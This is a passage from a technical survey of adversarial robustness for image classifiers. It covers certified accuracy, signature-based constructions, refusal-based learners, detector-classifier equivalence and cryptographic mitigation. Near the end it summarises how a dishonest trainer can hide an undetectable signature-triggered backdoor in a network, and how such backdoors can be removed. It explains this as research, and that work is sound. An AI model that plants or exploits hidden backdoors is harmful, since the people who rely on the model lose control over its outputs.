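| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

The true robust accuracy of each network lies between the values in the last two columns. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these values differ by little more than a percentage point, so a new attack could lower the measured accuracy only slightly.

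Getting that certainty means giving up a lot of accuracy. The uncertified record at 8/255 is 75.3%, more than twice De Palma's certified accuracy, and the certified network misclassifies 45% of unaltered pictures. The adversarially trained network that it imitated kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. De Palma tried to verify that network on the first 500 test pictures, with up to ten minutes for each, but could not certify any correct predictions.

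Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, improved on this method by training the network to imitate the other network's final outputs instead of its internal signals. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points in a like-for-like comparison. Both studies use ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero when their input is negative. The best certified results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 come from a different design, whose outputs can never change by more than the input does. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that budget.

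## Digital signatures and the right to refuse an input

A certificate covers every change within a set limit, including changes that no attacker could find. Cryptography uses a weaker standard, under which a cipher only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody applied this standard to classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They built tasks in which small changes to many inputs would make the classifier err, but no efficient attacker can find those changes unless standard cryptographic assumptions are false.

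### Signing every input

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret signing key uses it to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature belongs to that message. Without the signing key, an efficient attacker can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

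Garg and colleagues start with any task and any classifier h for it, however fragile. In the simplest version of their construction, every input x comes with a signature on x. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise refuses to answer. The attacker can query this classifier and draw fresh samples, and wins if it submits an input that stays within the budget but gets a different label from the original's. A refusal counts as a failed attack if the attacker changed the input, and as an ordinary error otherwise.

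An attacker who changes x must forge a signature on the changed version. Finding a second valid signature on the same x doesn't help, because the classifier still outputs h(x). An efficient attacker's success rate therefore stays at h's initial error, apart from a negligible chance of forgery. An attacker with unlimited time can try every signature until one passes.

This version has two flaws. First, the classifier needs the verification key, which a learner can't work out from examples. If the rules allowed someone to give the learner extra information, such as this key, that person could supply the correct classifier instead. Second, only the owner of the signing key could draw new samples.

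The full version therefore creates a fresh pair of keys for each input and puts the verification key in the input. Anyone can then produce samples, and the learner needs no extra help. But an attacker could create a new pair of keys, alter the picture, sign it, and swap in the new verification key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over enough bits that a decoder can recover it even after a fixed share of them are changed. Swapping the key then takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

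For example, suppose the picture has 784 black or white pixels, the signature has 500 bits, and changing 20 pixels is enough to make h fail. Suppose also that the encoded key has 20,000 bits and can still be decoded after 2,000 of them are changed. An attacker with unlimited time needs at most 520 changes. An efficient attacker needs more than 2,000, so even changing every pixel would not be enough.

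The gap widens for longer inputs, because the number of changes that the encoded key survives grows in proportion to its length n, while the signature's length grows only as a power of log n. Signatures that short require the strong assumption that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

The gap doesn't depend on choosing a bad h, because Garg and colleagues can also start from tasks like those of Bubeck and colleagues, on which no efficient learner finds a robust classifier. After they add signatures, unlimited attackers still almost always defeat the classifier that any efficient learner produces, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

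### A version that always answers

Some classifiers can't refuse an input. A car that reads a traffic sign has to do something, even if the picture looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1.

Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't valid if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

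An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies or changing enough bits to alter the decoded message or key, and either takes more changes than the budget allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires only one valid copy, but the attacker has to forge it. The classifier makes no mistakes on untouched inputs and almost none under efficient attack. An attacker with unlimited time can turn every 0 into a 1 by overwriting one copy with a forgery, which makes the classifier wrong half the time.

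Unlike the first construction, this one can't protect an existing classifier, because the task consists entirely of checking signatures.

### Why the efficient attack fails on signed inputs

The 2018 attack requires independent coordinates, but a signature depends on the key and on every bit of the message. The first construction also violates a second premise by letting the classifier refuse an input. In the second construction, only the independence premise fails. The same search can target the answer 1, which half of all inputs already produce, even though the classifier makes no errors to target. If the bits were independent, MUCIO would reach that answer from nearly every input with a number of changes on the order of the square root of the input's length, which for long inputs is well below the number the attacker is allowed.

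The search fails when the attacker tries to complete an input at random, because producing a valid signature for a fixed message and verification key requires the signing key. The attacker can instead complete the input with a new key pair, but the result then differs from the original in far more bits than the attack is allowed to change.

### A gap implies hard problems in NP

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that attackers with unlimited time succeed noticeably more often than efficient attackers, that anyone can sample the data efficiently, and that it is easy to check whether a change is within the budget. Then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average.

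The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into the problem of solving a logical formula. For a trained classifier and a test input x with label y, the formula is true exactly when x′ is within the budget and the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. For the second construction, about half of these formulas have solutions, but efficient algorithms solve almost none of them.

A puzzle that combines many formulas and requires solutions to a quarter of them nearly always has a solution. Combining many of these larger puzzles then reduces an efficient solver's chance of success to almost nothing.

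A defender therefore can't prove such a gap without proving that P ≠ NP, and has to assume that certain problems are hard, as cryptographers do. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap would also provide useful cryptography. Cryptographers usually need puzzles whose maker knows the solution, but the maker of these puzzles may not know it.

### The objection that the task is artificial

Ordinary photographs don't come with a signature and an encoded key. Garg and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that, before their work, there was no provable evidence that computational hardness could help a defender. They add that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so a similar gap might exist on natural tasks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls distributions like the one they construct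 "unnatural".

The first part of the reply is convincing, because the construction proves that the 2018 attack can't extend to every data distribution. The second part is weaker, because all of the difficulty comes from the signature rather than the picture. An ordinary network's input can also be changed in exponentially many ways, but a few gradient steps are enough to find a change that fools the network.

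De Palma's certificates bound any such gap on one real task, CIFAR-10. At 8/255, attackers with unlimited time could lower the certified network's accuracy by at most 1.3 points more than AutoAttack did. The gap could be larger on the more accurate networks that nobody can certify.

Nobody appears to have shown computational robustness on a natural task. Some recent theory aims instead for classifiers that resist all attackers, without any cryptographic assumption. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study Gaussian data in d dimensions and consider classifiers for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best of these, with at most a constant times Kr of inputs within a chosen distance r of its boundary. If Kr is at most ε,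 the running time is about d^(K²/ε²). For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They write that provable robustness for large modern systems remains far off.

Signatures can protect real inputs if the defender controls where they come from. A camera with a built-in signing key could sign every picture, and the classifier could refuse any picture that was unsigned or had been altered after signing, however slightly. But the camera would also sign a picture of a traffic sign that someone had covered with stickers. Signatures also wouldn't help a filter for offensive images, because its inputs come from strangers.

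### Refusing without signatures

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied what refusal can achieve when inputs carry no signature. Their learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker with unlimited computing power, who knows h and the learning algorithm, then replaces any number of n honest test inputs with anything. The learner sees the whole batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to classify.

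The learner may give wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of the batch, and its rule may refuse at most a fraction ε of the original, honest inputs.

The method assumes that the concept belongs to a known class of rules:

1. Find a rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet refused.
2. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, since the training data can't show which of them is right.
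3. Repeat until no such rule exists.

The concept agrees with h on the training examples. When the search stops, the concept and h can therefore disagree only on answered inputs that make up at most a fraction ε of the batch, or on inputs that the learner refuses. The method never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses a new honest input.

The guaranteed ε is about

√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) )

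where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on 784-pixel pictures, d is 785. With a million training examples and a million test inputs, the guarantee allows 18% wrong answers and 18% refusals of honest inputs. Lowering both to 1% takes about 470 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no method can do much better.

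The learner needs to see the inputs as a batch before it decides which to refuse. If it fixed its refusals in advance, an attacker who found one mistake could submit the same input a million times. In a batch, the learner can detect these copies because another rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on all of them.

The existence theorem does not apply to this defence, because it can refuse inputs. However, the limit on refusals covers only honest inputs, so an attacker who alters every input may get them all refused. This is harmful when the inputs are a car's images of the road, though acceptable when they are a spammer's own messages.

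The guarantee also holds if an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training set, but it doesn't cover the attacker in the poisoning theorem, who replaces examples.

Speed is another problem, because the method relies on an oracle that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that this task is NP-hard even for very simple classes. The paper also proves that an efficient learner that may refuse only the whole batch can be converted into one that refuses individual inputs. An efficient learner of either kind for linear rules on arbitrary data would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

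That obstacle disappears if the learner can ask for the true labels of inputs it chooses before seeing the batch. Klivans and colleagues can then handle linear rules efficiently on any data. In the 2018 theorems, the attacker had this kind of access.

Other follow-up work changes the algorithm or the setting. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) first trains a classifier by fitting a polynomial, then uses unlabelled inputs from both sources to decide what to refuse. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies an online version, where the learner must decide about each input as it arrives.

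### Detecting small changes

Most practical detectors examine one picture at a time and look for signs of small changes. In Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds on a picture if it labels the untouched version correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every version within distance ε of it. Refusing an untouched picture counts as an error.

Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is equally robust at distance ε/2. When the detector refuses a picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that picture. If the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector gives no wrong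 labels.

The search would take far too long for a real network, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Limits on how robust any classifier can be therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the perturbation size. For example, if every classifier for a task fails when an attacker changes 85 pixels, every detector fails when the attacker changes 170.

The signature construction doesn't conflict with this result. Tramèr's proof requires a detector that withstands every change within the budget, and the signature check withstands only changes that an efficient attacker can find.

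Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows five of the claims.

| Data | Distance | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
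| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Maximum norm | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Only the third claim in the table is plausible by this test. Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Certified defences fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

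A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector with twice the budget, but the detector refuses many honest users' pictures. It refuses any picture that a change within the classifier's budget would move to a different answer. If the CIFAR-10 record network's 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 is exact, it could be turned into a detector for changes of up to 16/255. That detector would answer correctly on only about 75% of untouched pictures, compared with 93.6% for the original network.

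Newer detectors should face the same check. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports about 93% robust accuracy against attacks adapted to its defence, at a 5% false-alarm rate. That score covers only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack, and Tramèr's definition would also count the false alarms as failures. One part of the defence, tested alone, had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found that adversarial training of the underlying classifier improved its detector, which is consistent with the link between robust detection and robust classification.

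### Correcting answers without detecting the attack

A defender might be able to correct an answer without knowing whether anyone attacked. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Głuch and Goldwasser, 2025) calls this mitigation. In its model, a trainer publishes a model f, and an attacker studies it and sends back a batch of any inputs. A detector must raise an alarm if f is wrong on more than a small share of the batch. A mitigator must either raise an alarm or give its own answers, which must be mostly right. Both must have only a small probability of raising an alarm on an honest batch. Everyone has limited computing time, and the comparison between detection and mitigation depends on how many samples of the task each side uses.

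For classification, mitigation and detection are equally possible. A detector can compare a mitigator's answers with f's and raise an alarm if many differ, since two different labels can't both be right. Unlike Tramèr's conversion, this one is efficient and doesn't limit the size of the change to the input.

The comparison fails for tasks such as writing text, where two different answers can both be right. Głuch and Goldwasser used several cryptographic tools to build such a task, which is as artificial as the signed pictures. Every correct answer is also a new, harder question. The attacker feeds f's answers back to f until one is a question that f can't answer correctly, and encryption hides how hard that question is. No efficient detector can recognise the attack, but a mitigator can answer correctly with about √K fresh samples, where K is the number of samples used in training. For K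 = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants.

Attackers can use signatures too. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a signature check inside a network. Anyone with the signing key can change the network's answer to an input by embedding a small signature in it. Querying the network without the key does not reveal the check.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows how to remove such backdoors without finding them if the true function has enough structure. For example, if the function f is linear, f(x) equals f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A defender can therefore choose r at random and query the network at x + r and r, neither of which is likely to contain the attacker's signature. The paper also proves that if the true labels follow no pattern, repairing a model is no more efficient than learning the task again from random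 samples.

A later version of Głuch and Goldwasser's paper describes an attacker's counterpart to the construction of Garg and colleagues. It takes any classification task and adds a public key and an encrypted 0 to every input. The true label flips if someone encrypts a 1 instead. An attacker encrypts a random bit, and without the secret key no efficient defender can distinguish the result from an honest input or do better than guess its label. Adding cryptography to a task can therefore make it impossible for efficient defenders to protect, just as signatures can make it safe from efficient attackers.
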